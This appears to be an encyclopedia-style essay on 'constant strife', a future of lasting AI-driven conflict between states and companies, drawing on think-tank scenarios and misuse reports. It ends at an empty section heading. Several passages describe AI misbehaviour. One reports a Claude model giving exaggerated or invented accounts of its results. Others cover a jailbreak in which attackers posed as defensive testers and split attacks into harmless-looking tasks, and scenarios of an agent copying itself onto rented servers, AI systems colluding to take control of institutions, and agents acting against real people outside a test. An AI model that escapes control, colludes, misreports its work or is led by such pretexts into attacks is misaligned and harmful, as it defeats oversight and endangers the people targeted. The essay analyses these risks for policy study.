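# Constant Strife: A Future of Lasting Conflict Among States and Companies Empowered by AI

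## What constant strife means

Constant strife is a possible future in which several powerful states or companies, strengthened by advanced artificial intelligence (AI), keep attacking, sabotaging and coercing one another for decades. None can win or make a settlement last, so each keeps spending on further conflict. Such a world could have many machines and still lose much of what they produce to weapons, defences and repairs.

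Advanced AI here means artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, and constant strife could begin with either. AGI is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work.

"Constant strife" is not a standard term and does not come from any single source. Writers also call much the same future multipolar competition, a second cold war or persistent conflict, and some coin their own names. In ISS Africa's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, the worst of four scenarios is "World@War", in which one conflict follows another and military spending and inequality both rise. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists global war between competing AI superpowers and global tyranny under a single actor as separate dangers. Constant strife is closer to the global war, except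 that it must be long-lasting, while a global war could be a single short catastrophe.

With the names so loose, the definition has to do the work. A world is in constant strife when it meets four conditions together:

- Mutual survival. Several actors have enough power to do serious harm, and none can eliminate or subdue the others.
- Heavy spending. The actors put a large share of their resources into conflict year after year, and not only in emergencies.
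- Real harm. They repeatedly kill, destroy, disable or coerce. Suspicion, insults and lost sales do not count.
- Persistence. The condition reproduces itself over decades, because each round leaves the actors with reasons and means for another.

"Large" has no agreed threshold, and reasonable people will set it in different places. Dafoe's *AI Governance* puts the world's military spending at about $2 trillion a year and treats it as one cost of "anarchy", the scholarly term for the lack of any authority above states. Few people would say the whole of today's world is in constant strife, so spending on that scale is not enough by itself to qualify.

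### Near relatives

Several familiar futures resemble constant strife and lack at least one of its conditions.

| Future | What it lacks | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One great war | Persistence | It ends in victory, collapse or exhaustion |
| An arms race that ends | Persistence, and often real harm | The rivals stop building, perhaps without ever having attacked |
| Peaceful market competition | Real harm | Firms take one another's customers and leave one another's data centres alone |
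| A stable balance of power | Real harm | Each side deters the others, and the weapons stay unused |
| Muddling through | Heavy spending, and harm on a comparable scale | Rivalry and damage continue, but institutions can absorb them |
| A singleton | Mutual survival | One decision-making order can stop every challenger |

Muddling through is the hardest of these to separate from constant strife because the two differ only in degree. A world of improvised fixes, with some sabotage every year and tolerable defence spending, could turn into one of constant strife without anyone noticing when the change happened.

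A company becomes a party to constant strife when it breaks into its rivals' systems, wrecks their equipment or hires armed force. Outspending them on research is just competition, which can still cause serious losses without any attack. Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for the way competitors trade away privacy, equality or safety to keep up.

### Multipolar does not mean violent

In a multipolar world, several actors have enough power that none can impose its will on the rest. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines the term more loosely, as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Neither definition requires the actors to fight. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) describes a multipolar future that may come about when governments recognise the danger of self-improving machines and sign treaties to hold back development.

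Some writers prefer several centres of power on safety grounds. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, imagines AI systems with different goals that coexist for a long time, though not for ever, because none can destroy or control the others. Wu argues that humans would be safer there than under one ruling AI, since if one system tried to exterminate people, its rivals might block it to stop it from gaining an advantage. The argument is speculative, and the arrangement it describes meets only the condition of mutual survival. It leaves open whether the conditions on spending and harm are met.

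The opposite of a multipolar world is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat to its own supremacy and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory (Bostrom 2005, *What is a Singleton?*). A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone followed because doing so benefited them. People and groups within it could still pursue quite different goals. A singleton rules out constant strife but doesn't guarantee a good life, and Bostrom warns that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad.

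An actor that wanted to create a singleton by force would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Takahashi takes the term from Bostrom but defines it more strictly, requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure against every possible move by its opponents. He argues that a slight lead in intelligence is far from enough, because in many problems the work grows so steeply with the number of variables that extra computing power brings only a logarithmic gain. For example, if predicting a rival takes 2ⁿ steps when n factors matter, an actor that can run C steps can handle n = log₂ C factors, so a thousandfold lead in computing adds only about ten factors.

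The arithmetic holds for problems where the work grows exponentially. Where the work grows more slowly, extra computing power helps more, so the argument suggests that a small lead is weak but doesn't prove that every lead is. Takahashi also allows that an actor that gets close to a decisive advantage by luck might secure it before the others catch up. Wu gives the atomic bomb as an example of a lead that was not enough, since the United States had it first but did not gain dominance over the Soviet Union.

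### Four hard cases

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined war so broadly that it requires no fighting. He compared it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. War, similarly, is a "known disposition" to fight that lasts as long as nobody has assurance to the contrary. This definition describes persistence well but is too broad for constant strife, as Hobbes's own two examples show.

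Hobbes's famous example is life without government. The weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others, and nobody can count on keeping a harvest, so nobody farms, builds or trades by sea. The strife there is real and constant, if small in scale, though individuals are much easier to eliminate than great powers. His other example is kings, who keep forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours, in the "posture of gladiators". Hobbes called this a posture of war too, but added that it does not bring the misery individuals suffer without government, because the kings uphold their subjects' industry. Such armed watchfulness meets the definition of constant strife only when the kings keep attacking each other.

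The clearest case of constant strife is fictional. Orwell's *1984* divides the world among three superstates that have been at war in changing combinations for twenty-five years. Even two of them together could not conquer the third. They fight over land at their edges that holds about a fifth of the world's people, and each new conqueror enslaves the inhabitants. The war uses up whatever the population does not need to stay alive. A single Floating Fortress, a giant sea platform, takes the labour that would have built several hundred cargo ships, and is later scrapped. The rulers need the resulting scarcity and fear to preserve their own hierarchies, so they keep fighting.

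All four conditions hold in Nineteen Eighty-Four, although the book within the novel also calls the war an imposture, which each ruling group wages against its own subjects. That changes the motive, but the war still kills people and destroys wealth, so it still counts as constant strife. The novel shows that the idea is coherent, but not how likely it is. Orwell's stalemate also depends on an assumption that fits AI badly. In his world, the art of war has barely changed for thirty or forty years, and none of the three powers ever gains a significant lead.

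Orwell had worked out the strategic half of this earlier, in his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*. He argued that cheap weapons give ordinary people a chance and expensive ones concentrate power. If the bomb was as hard to make as a battleship, two or three great states would hold it, tacitly agree not to use it on one another, and settle into a "peace that is no peace". He described such a state as being in a permanent "cold war" with its neighbours. Oxford University Press' *George Orwell and the origin of the term ‘cold war’* (2015) explains that writers had already applied the phrase to some of Hitler's policies in 1938. Orwell seems to have been the first to use it for the conditions after the Second World War.

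The Cold War is a less clear case of constant strife than the novel. The United States and the Soviet Union could not eliminate each other without inviting their own destruction. They armed heavily for four decades but never fought each other openly. Instead, people died in Korea, Vietnam, Angola, Afghanistan and other places where one or both superpowers sent troops, money or weapons. If deaths in these proxy wars count, as it seems they should, the Cold War was a mild form of constant strife. It looks like a stable balance of power only if we count just the harm that great powers do to each other's territory, and Orwell had already raised the possibility that the great states would threaten only those who could not retaliate. The strife was mild partly because the superpowers kept some agreements, such as those on nuclear testing, and partly because much of Europe was at peace.

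China's Warring States period, usually dated from about 475 to 221 BC, is a clearer and longer example of constant strife. Seven large states fought, allied, betrayed one another and reorganized their governments to fight better. Mutual survival held only among these large states, which conquered the smaller ones around them, and it ended when Qin conquered its six rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC.

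In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Victoria Hui disputes the common belief that rivals always check a would-be conqueror. She compares China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. Both had frequent war, sovereign territorial states and a balance of power, but only China ended under one ruler. Her explanation is that a state seeking domination can split the coalitions against it, deceive and terrorise its enemies, and reform itself until its conquests provide the resources for more. China's two centuries of stalemate were real strife, but they were poor evidence that the stalemate would last.

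### What advanced AI might change

Rivals have sustained long conflicts without AI. The argument for treating AI-driven conflict separately is that AI would change how fast actors fight, who does the fighting and the work, and how quickly power shifts between rivals.

Most accounts start with speed because it is the easiest to picture. Dafoe warns that AI could let a crisis escalate faster than humans can manage, a "flash war", and that in cyber operations the advantage of acting quickly could make it impractical to wait for human approval. Autonomous weapons would create the same pressure in the use of physical force. They might also remove a restraint on long wars, since a government that loses machines instead of soldiers faces less grief and anger at home. This last point is an inference, and the grief would return if an enemy bombed cities.

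Labour may matter more than weapons. It takes about two decades to raise and educate an engineer, but the owner of a trained AI system can run as many copies as the available computers allow. A state with AGI could expand its staff of weapons designers, analysts and hackers by buying chips. Dafoe argues that national power has depended increasingly on educated, free and supportive citizens for about two hundred years, and that AI could reverse this trend if it replaces their work and reduces rulers' need for their support. Hobbes could be fairly relaxed about armed kings because they protected the industry of their subjects, but a ruler whose revenue and army both come from machines has less reason to protect it.

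AI could also make the balance of power more volatile. Dafoe notes that once a state could answer any nuclear attack with thermonuclear weapons of its own, further warheads added little; the 300th was worth far less than the first. AI may have no such plateau. Each improvement could bring a further military or economic advantage, giving rivals a lasting reason to race. Dafoe offers his claims about AI's effects as hypotheses, and this one is especially uncertain because it depends on how far the technology can go and how quickly rivals can copy it.

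Rapid shifts in power would keep every actor frightened and spending, but they could also give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, and the strife would end as it did in China. Orwell's superstates never faced that danger because their weapons had stopped improving. Anyone who predicts constant strife among actors with AGI has to explain why, through decades of fast invention, no actor gains a large enough lead to win.

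## How published scenarios portray rivalry, cooperation and muddling through

Organisations that advise governments have published several sets of scenarios for a world with advanced AI. These are stories about how events might go, written so that officials can test their plans against them. Some come close to constant strife, describing a world in which strong, heavily armed rivals barely trust each other. None of the scenarios covers enough time to show how a stalemate would last through decades of fast invention.

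### How researchers build the scenarios

Most of the studies start from a few open questions and combine the possible answers. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, combines the answers to two questions into eight scenarios. The first question is whether one actor or many would develop AGI. The second is whether AGI would strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries, weaken both, or never arrive because development halted. The researchers revised the scenarios after testing early drafts on 26 interviewees, mostly AI experts. They chose scenarios for the size of their effects and included some they thought unlikely.

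Pavel and colleagues also considered an outcome in which AGI strengthens the United States and its adversaries equally. They included no scenarios for it in their grid because, they argued, such growth often ends up favouring one side. That may be right, but constant strife requires this kind of parity, and they don't examine how long it could last.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, based the five scenarios in *The future of AI* on factors that could shape AI's course. Between August 2024 and April 2025, it listed 25 such factors and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether an international safety agreement exists, which gave 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types and consulted outside experts.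 Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) published the resulting five scenarios, each with two endings, in *Advanced AI*.

One combination that the Centre for Future Generations discarded is an arms race without AI that speeds up AI research at least threefold. It assumed that governments would not treat AI as a security priority without that acceleration. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, does not make this assumption and includes a future in which AI progress slows but the great powers are still intensely hostile to each other.

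The British study updates a set of scenarios from 2023, for which the office consulted more than 70 experts. It rates each of its five futures from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, including capability, security and global cooperation. Even at the highest cooperation rating, countries agree on shared standards for AI but still compete and build military AI, so the scale measures how well governments contain rivalry.

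Other studies don't use a grid. *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a workshop held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Its main finding is that governments should prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Besides war and tyranny, it warns that some countries may decline by adopting AI too slowly, and that people may lose their say in decisions by adopting it too eagerly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, supposes that AGI is near or already exists. It then uses the history of US-China rivalry to reason through four phases, from both countries pursuing AGI to both having it.

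### Rivalry

In RAND's Cold War 2 scenario, the United States and China are rivals in AGI, but no one attacks anyone. AGI stays so expensive that only large companies and states can build it, and the two countries pull ahead of everyone else. Each tries and fails to deny the other chips and research, and they end up with roughly equal AGI. They compete to make other countries dependent on their systems, while drones, crewless ships and AI-driven cyber weapons raise the risk of an accidental clash, especially around Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues class this as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear military and economic edge.

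In Cold War 2, therefore, the rivals survive and probably spend heavily, but there is no real harm. The scenario resembles Hobbes's description of armed kings watching each other across their frontiers. It gives no dates, so it doesn't show how long the rivalry would last.

In The Wild Frontier, by Pavel and colleagues, AGI turns out to be cheap and export controls fail. Powerful models spread to states, companies, criminals and political radicals because developers release them or thieves copy them. Some careless developers train superintelligence, and malfunctioning systems damage critical infrastructure. Governments use up their resources responding to one disruption after another and lose power to everyone else. An earlier draft, called "Anarchy", went further and described weakened states, fragmented societies and informal warfare.

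This scenario involves plenty of harm but less rivalry. Accidents, crime and layoffs cause damage, as do enemies, and it's unclear whether any group of rivals would last long enough to keep fighting one another. Pavel and colleagues compare it with the 1960s, when it seemed possible that many countries would follow China in building nuclear weapons. Far fewer did than people feared. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because bomb material is hard to make and easy to guard, while a thief can copy a trained model like any other file.

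Arms race, by the Centre for Future Generations, is the fullest rivalry scenario. In 2026 an American company shows its government a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software without help. The President brings the three leading companies into a secret project known to about 200 people. China finds out, merges its own companies into a consortium, and in 2027 steals several American models. In February 2028 an American cyberattack cuts much of the power to China's main AI site and sets China back about a month. China retaliates by disrupting the power grids near American data centres, but backup generators limit the damage. Five months later China proposes a mutual pause on military AI, tied to its aims in the Taiwan Strait. The United States refuses because neither side could check that the other had stopped.

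The story then splits in two. In Hot war, a single large war escalates very quickly. Chinese troops land on Taiwan, automated command systems strike back within seconds, and each country bombs the other's data centres. The story ends with the United States warning that it will treat another attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike.

In the other ending, Multipolar world, China blockades Taiwan and threatens to use nuclear weapons unless the United States halts its secret AI work. Both sides back down and pause some military programmes. Auditors from other countries move into data centres and chip factories. Cyberattacks still occasionally hit AI infrastructure, followed by threats of missile strikes, but each crisis fades because neither side will escalate on intelligence it cannot verify. The European Union, which has a large part in the monitoring, wins the right to build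 its own advanced AI, and the world settles into three blocs.

Among these stories, the "Multipolar world" ending is the closest match to constant strife. Several powers survive, the attacks recur, and each accusation leads to another. But the harm seems small compared with that of the Cold War's proxy wars, and the ending covers only about eighteen months, from mid-2028 to late 2029. The strife might also end if the blocs can avoid war for two more years, because new chips that record and restrict AI training might replace the old ones and make a truce verifiable.

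Two British scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, show what might turn rivalry into serious harm. In both, AI reaches the same level by 2030, the lowest on the scale, and states launch frequent AI-enabled cyberattacks. In Slow Burn, defenders use AI to find and repair weaknesses, so the attacks do little to raise tensions. In Open Frontier, attackers generally outpace defenders. The attacks disrupt critical infrastructure, state cyberwarfare drives escalation, and a conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of computing power. The world has largely divided into American and Chinese spheres.

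The Government Office for Science assumed those outcomes from the start, so the two scenarios cannot prove that strong defence keeps the peace, but they do show which assumption matters most. Powerful models are also much easier for hostile groups to obtain in Open Frontier than in Slow Burn, which makes the comparison less clear. Even so, firms in Open Frontier keep adopting AI and the economy grows, so the scenario seems meant to depict a world that is badly harassed but still working.

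Companies rarely attack each other in these stories. The closest example is Silicon blackmail, another ending from the Centre for Future Generations, in which five American companies dominate the AI market. Two of them suspend their European operations over tighter regulation, and the others threaten to leave unless the rules are weakened. This coercion could do real economic damage, but Europe has nothing comparable to threaten in return, so the result looks more like domination than strife.

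### Cooperation

In the cooperative scenarios, governments usually start working together after an accident. In one from the Centre for Future Generations, an AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers in 2027 and steals only about $140,000 through scams and small thefts before its maker and the American military shut it down. The escape frightens governments enough that they hold a security summit, jointly fund safety research and set up a hotline between the American and Chinese leaders.

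What happens next depends on a technical discovery. In the ending called Licensed utopia, researchers learn in 2029 to detect when an AI system is being deceptive, and within months they can correct it. The treaty follows in 2031. It lets companies build models up to a capability limit, which the member countries review each year and can raise only by a large majority. Licensed companies accept inspections and pay a 25% tax on AI, and the members share the revenue. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, enforces the rules. In 2032 a country outside the treaty tries and fails to steal a model, and the members respond by suspending new licences and tightening security.

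This order of events makes the story weaker evidence for diplomacy. In the scenario's other ending, the governments are just as frightened, but the technical work lags behind and cooperation weakens. On this account, a treaty needs a reliable way to see what AI systems are doing, which fear alone can't provide.

Accidents may also divide countries. In "Decentralised mayhem", a different ending by the same authors, criminals use freely available models to attack retailers, transport firms and local governments. When the victims are in a rival bloc, the leading powers often ignore the attacks. A scare probably unites governments best when everyone feels exposed and nobody can blame an enemy or enjoy an enemy's losses.

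Cooperation can also be limited to allies. In RAND's Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, the United States and its allies agree on common rules and together keep advanced chips from China and Russia. In the British scenario Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead allies to set shared safety standards. International red lines keep humans involved in most military uses of AI. Compliance outside the alliance is partial, though, and governments suspect certain countries of cheating.

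### Muddling through

RAND's The Corked Bottle describes a treaty that doesn't end the rivalry. A large AI malfunction, perhaps one that damages critical infrastructure, leads the United States, China and others to restrict AGI development and allow monitoring of their data centres. The United States and China then both break the rules in secret. Inspection is patchy, so each watches the other for indirect signs of cheating, such as a run of scientific breakthroughs or unusually fast growth. The treaty still slows AGI development and keeps AGI away from smaller groups.

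Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country scores 4 if it cheats while the other complies, 3 if both comply, 2 if both cheat, and 1 if it complies while the other cheats. Each country gains one point by cheating, whatever its rival does, so both cheat and get 2, though both would have preferred 3. In The Corked Bottle, the fear of accidents weakens this incentive, since a country that cheats too boldly may be the first to suffer from its own system. The balance in the scenario is stable for the moment but always close to tipping over.

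Unstable pause, the less happy ending of the Centre for Future Generations' cooperation scenario, reaches a similar outcome through different events. The United States and China allow research on stronger models but forbid their public release. In 2031 an American company has a system as good as a specialised scientist in most fields, and the President approves a twelve-month trial inside sealed government facilities. China does the same within days. Both governments call the trials confidence-building measures, while their generals treat them as a race for advantage. The pause is already breaking down, although there has been no attack.

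CNAS recommends something like muddling through as a policy. It argues that rivalry and the need for coordination will always conflict, and that governments should manage the tension instead of relying entirely on competition or trust. It notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. But it also advises the United States to prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and to rehearse the situations in which it might intervene to stop China from building it. If both governments followed this advice, they could muddle through for years, or the stealing could lead to something much worse even as they kept talking.

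### Domination, and attempts to prevent it

One power prevails in three of RAND's scenarios. In The New '90s, American developers are more than a year ahead and the government decides who gets access to their best systems. In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI helps China's rulers monitor their population and cope with job losses, while the United States struggles with unrest at home. In The AGI Coup, AI systems cooperate with one another, gain control of institutions that can no longer function without them, and come to dominate world politics. Pavel and colleagues point to *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, for a more detailed account of how AI systems might collude.

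A lead in AGI may not be enough for a country to dominate its rivals. CNAS argues that the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military strength at a reasonable cost, and that this could sometimes be unworkable. If so, rivals would have more time to catch up, as constant strife requires.

Fear of domination can also start a war. In RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing, China concludes that the American lead will soon be permanent and considers seizing control of Taiwan. The paper compares China's position with Japan's before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, when economic pressure persuaded Japanese leaders that war was better than decline. It adds that China has nuclear weapons and close trading ties with the rest of the world, either of which might hold it back.

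The British scenario Take-Off combines rivalry with loss of control over AI. The United States has the strongest AI, China is close behind, and safety work suffers as they race. By 2030, AI systems with hidden goals have significant control over critical systems. Rivals who expect decades of conflict with each other could lose control to their own AI systems long before those decades are over.

### Four worlds compared

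The published stories support this table's descriptions of power and harm. The last two columns rely more on inference, because few of the stories run long enough to show what holds a world together or how it ends.

| World | Who holds power | How much harm is normal | What keeps it in place | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strife | Several states or companies, none able to win | Repeated sabotage, coercion and killing | Each round leaves the rivals with reasons and means for another | One side wins, the rivals exhaust themselves, or a settlement finally holds |
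| Cooperation | Several states that accept common rules and inspection | Some crime, accidents and attempted theft | Members expect the others to comply and inspectors to catch cheats | A major member cheats or leaves, or inspection stops working |
| Muddling through | Several states and companies, with weak rules | Intrusions and occasional sabotage that institutions can absorb | The rivals fear open conflict but trust each other too little for a firm treaty | It slides into strife, grows into cooperation, or lets one side pull ahead |
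| Domination by one power | One state, company or AI system | Anything from very little to severe repression | The leader can stop every challenger | The leader collapses from within, loses its edge or gives up power |

### One suspected attack, four responses

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. An American data centre that trains military AI loses its cooling system, and work stops for nine days. Engineers discover that someone has altered the control software. The code resembles a tool Chinese intelligence has used, but criminals might have copied the tool, or a contractor might have installed a faulty update. Investigators put the chance of Chinese sabotage at 60%.

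The government can make two mistakes. It can ignore a real attack, with a loss of L because the attacker may try again, or punish an innocent rival, with a loss of W. If p is the probability that the rival did it, the expected loss is pL from ignoring the incident and (1 − p)W from retaliating. Retaliation has the smaller expected loss when p is greater than W/(W + L). This leaves out a good deal, including how the rival would respond to justified retaliation, but it shows how governments with identical evidence could reasonably act in opposite ways.

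In constant strife, punishing the wrong country does little harm (W), because relations are already ruined and that country is probably planning an attack anyway. Ignoring a real attack does much more (L). If W is 1 and L is 3, the government needs to be only 25% sure of the culprit to retaliate, so it quickly cuts the power to a Chinese data centre. China now has an attack to answer, whether or not it was guilty. Both countries spend more on generators, guards and hidden sites.

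Cooperating countries have much more to lose from a false accusation, since it could destroy the treaty. With W at 9 and L at 1, the threshold is 90%, and 60% is well below it. The government calls in the treaty's inspectors, who examine the software and question both sides. The members can suspend China's licences if the inspectors confirm sabotage, but if a careless contractor was to blame, the dispute ends with a lawsuit.

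A government that is muddling through may put W at 2 and L at 1, which gives a threshold of about 67%. The evidence falls just short of that, though one more piece could be enough to reach it. The President calls Beijing, which denies everything, and officials then impose a few sanctions, expel some suspected spies and strengthen the data centre. They may keep the incident quiet, as the American government does in *Arms race* after it discovers the theft of its models.

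Under domination, no rival state could survive an open fight with the leader, so the outage becomes a police matter, and investigators look for a criminal, a rebel group or a disloyal employee. A restrained ruler might punish only the culprit, while an abusive one might use the outage as an excuse to arrest its critics. Punishing the wrong party does either ruler little harm, because the victim cannot retaliate.

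### What the scenarios cannot show

None of these studies estimates how likely constant strife is. The Government Office for Science treats likelihood as outside its scope, and Pavel and colleagues looked for extreme outcomes. The Centre for Future Generations left out a future in which powerful, freely available models cause no large-scale misuse. It explained that it did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because the harmless version was unlikely. The number of scenarios that contain conflict therefore reflects what the researchers wanted officials to prepare for more than how likely conflict is.

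The interviews for the RAND study come closest to a survey. The researchers asked each of 26 experts, chosen for their prominence, "which outcome do you view as most likely?" The options were human-controlled progress, a halt to AGI, rule by AI, dominance by one country or alliance, and anarchy, but not a long contest between equals. Pavel and colleagues report the themes of the answers without a count, which would not have meant much for such a small and selective sample. Some experts favoured an international AGI project and others a permanent American lead, and the group doubted that international rules would work.

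Pavel and colleagues also cite a survey, published in January 2024, of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It put the chance that machines could automate all human tasks by 2047 at 50%. This figure doesn't measure the chance of war between the United States and China, or of an AI arms race. Even a good forecast of whether such a war would happen would not show how long the conflict would last.

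Detail also makes a story more convincing but less probable. Suppose a scenario depends on ten successive events, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have occurred. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The Multipolar world scenario depends on at least that many events, including a secret American project, a successful theft, a blockade and a last-minute retreat from nuclear war. Yet people tend to judge more detailed stories as more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about the same break preceded by a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario required both the break and an invasion.

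The economist Thomas Schelling, quoted by Pavel and colleagues, worried about the opposite error, that planners tend to treat the unfamiliar as improbable and so never consider it seriously. Scenarios help planners avoid this. To avoid both errors, a reader can ignore the plot and argue about the assumptions, such as whether AGI will stay expensive or whether inspectors can find a hidden data centre.

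The scenarios' short or missing timelines are the most serious limit on using them to judge constant strife. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios end between 2028 and 2032. The British scenarios describe 2030 and add a few cautious paragraphs about 2040. RAND's have no timetable. A standoff still under way in 2029 could be the start of forty years of strife or could end by 2031.

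## The forms conflict would take among states and companies

Most of the conflict in a world of constant strife would probably consist of hostile acts short of open battle between armed forces, such as intrusion, sabotage and coercion. Rivals who cannot win an open war have good reason to prefer such acts. States, criminals and companies already use AI for many of them, so the scenarios can be compared with real evidence. That evidence is strongest for espionage, while claims about deliberate sabotage of a rival's AI are still mostly guesswork.

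### Espionage and stolen models

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In September 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, discovered that a group was using Claude to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

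The attackers persuaded Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Their software then split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped the target's network, found a weak point, wrote code to exploit it, tried the passwords it collected and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

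AI mainly saves attackers skilled labour. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude works on an intrusion for up to four hours and the human operator for up to ten minutes. At that rate, one person could in principle run 24 intrusions at once. The real number must have been lower, because the operators had to check everything Claude claimed to have found, as it often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. Only a handful of the attempted intrusions succeeded.

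Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. Its AI agents monitored whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Until recently, attackers had to spend time and money getting around each new detection method. The group planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system.

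Another group, based in China, included two undergraduates. Its AI agents searched network equipment for unknown security flaws while their owners were away, and one search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

All of this comes from Anthropic's own account of how people abused its products. The company picked the most striking cases, it can see only what passes through its models, and outsiders can't easily check whom it blames. The general pattern is still believable because the two reports describe unrelated groups using similar methods.

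Stealing an AI model could be worth more than stealing documents. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and a thief who copied the file would have the model its developer spent years building. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. A rival state's theft of a leading model's weights drives the plot of *Arms race*, but as far as the public record shows, such a theft is still conjecture.

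### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

In 2015, Russian hackers cut power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours without using AI. The attack took a skilled team months to prepare, and the worry is that AI will let many more people carry out such attacks more often.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures part of this by having models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that a model had completed an entire attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December AISI had a much harder network, with modern security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took control of this network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's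 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the typical successful run by the newer of the two took about 15 hours and cost $168.

The price is startling, but the test favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The network had automatic protection but no human defenders, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

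The test was also run on an office network, so it didn't cover two steps needed to shut down a power station: getting from the office computers to the machines that run the turbines, and doing damage that the engineers can't quickly undo.

The speed of improvement may matter more than any single result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The difference is larger than it sounds:

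- Doubling every 8 months multiplies the length by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year.
- Doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9.

Two later models did better than either trend predicted, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster one.

These abilities also spread quickly. AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a 4 to 7 month lag means that open-weight models can handle tasks between about a third and just over half as long as the best models can. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate measurements, but it suggests that a poor state or a criminal gang would not be far behind.

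Real attacks so far have mostly stolen data. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't report how much damage they did. Criminals who broke into an energy company using Claude claimed they could control the electric-car chargers in its customers' homes. If the claim is true, the break-in is a small example of how data theft could turn into an attack on the power supply.

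In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin imagines a worst case in which hackers backed by a hostile state release a virus against a country's financial system. It spreads through AI systems that banks, hospitals and armed forces all depend on, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money. Martin says his ratings of such scenarios rest on intuition. The scenario requires many institutions to share the same weakness and have no working fallback, which is plausible for some services but doubtful for others.

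Some incidents may have no attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) records several cases that year in which AI agents under test took actions nobody had ordered. In AISI's own case, the agents acted against real people outside the test.

### Sabotage of computing facilities

AI makes data centres worth attacking. If a country's weapons design, intelligence work and economic growth depend on a few enormous sites, a rival can slow all three by damaging the sites' power supply or cooling.

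A subtler attack would sabotage the work inside the building without damaging the building itself. The best precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant until many of them broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The AI equivalent would introduce small errors into a training run, so that a model costing billions of dollars turned out slightly worse than it should have. Training runs also go wrong on their own, so the victim might never be sure it had been attacked.

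A long sabotage campaign between AI rivals is still conjecture. It fits constant strife well, though, because sabotage usually delays a rival without defeating it, so a saboteur who wanted the delay to last would have to keep attacking.

### Automated weapons and proxy wars

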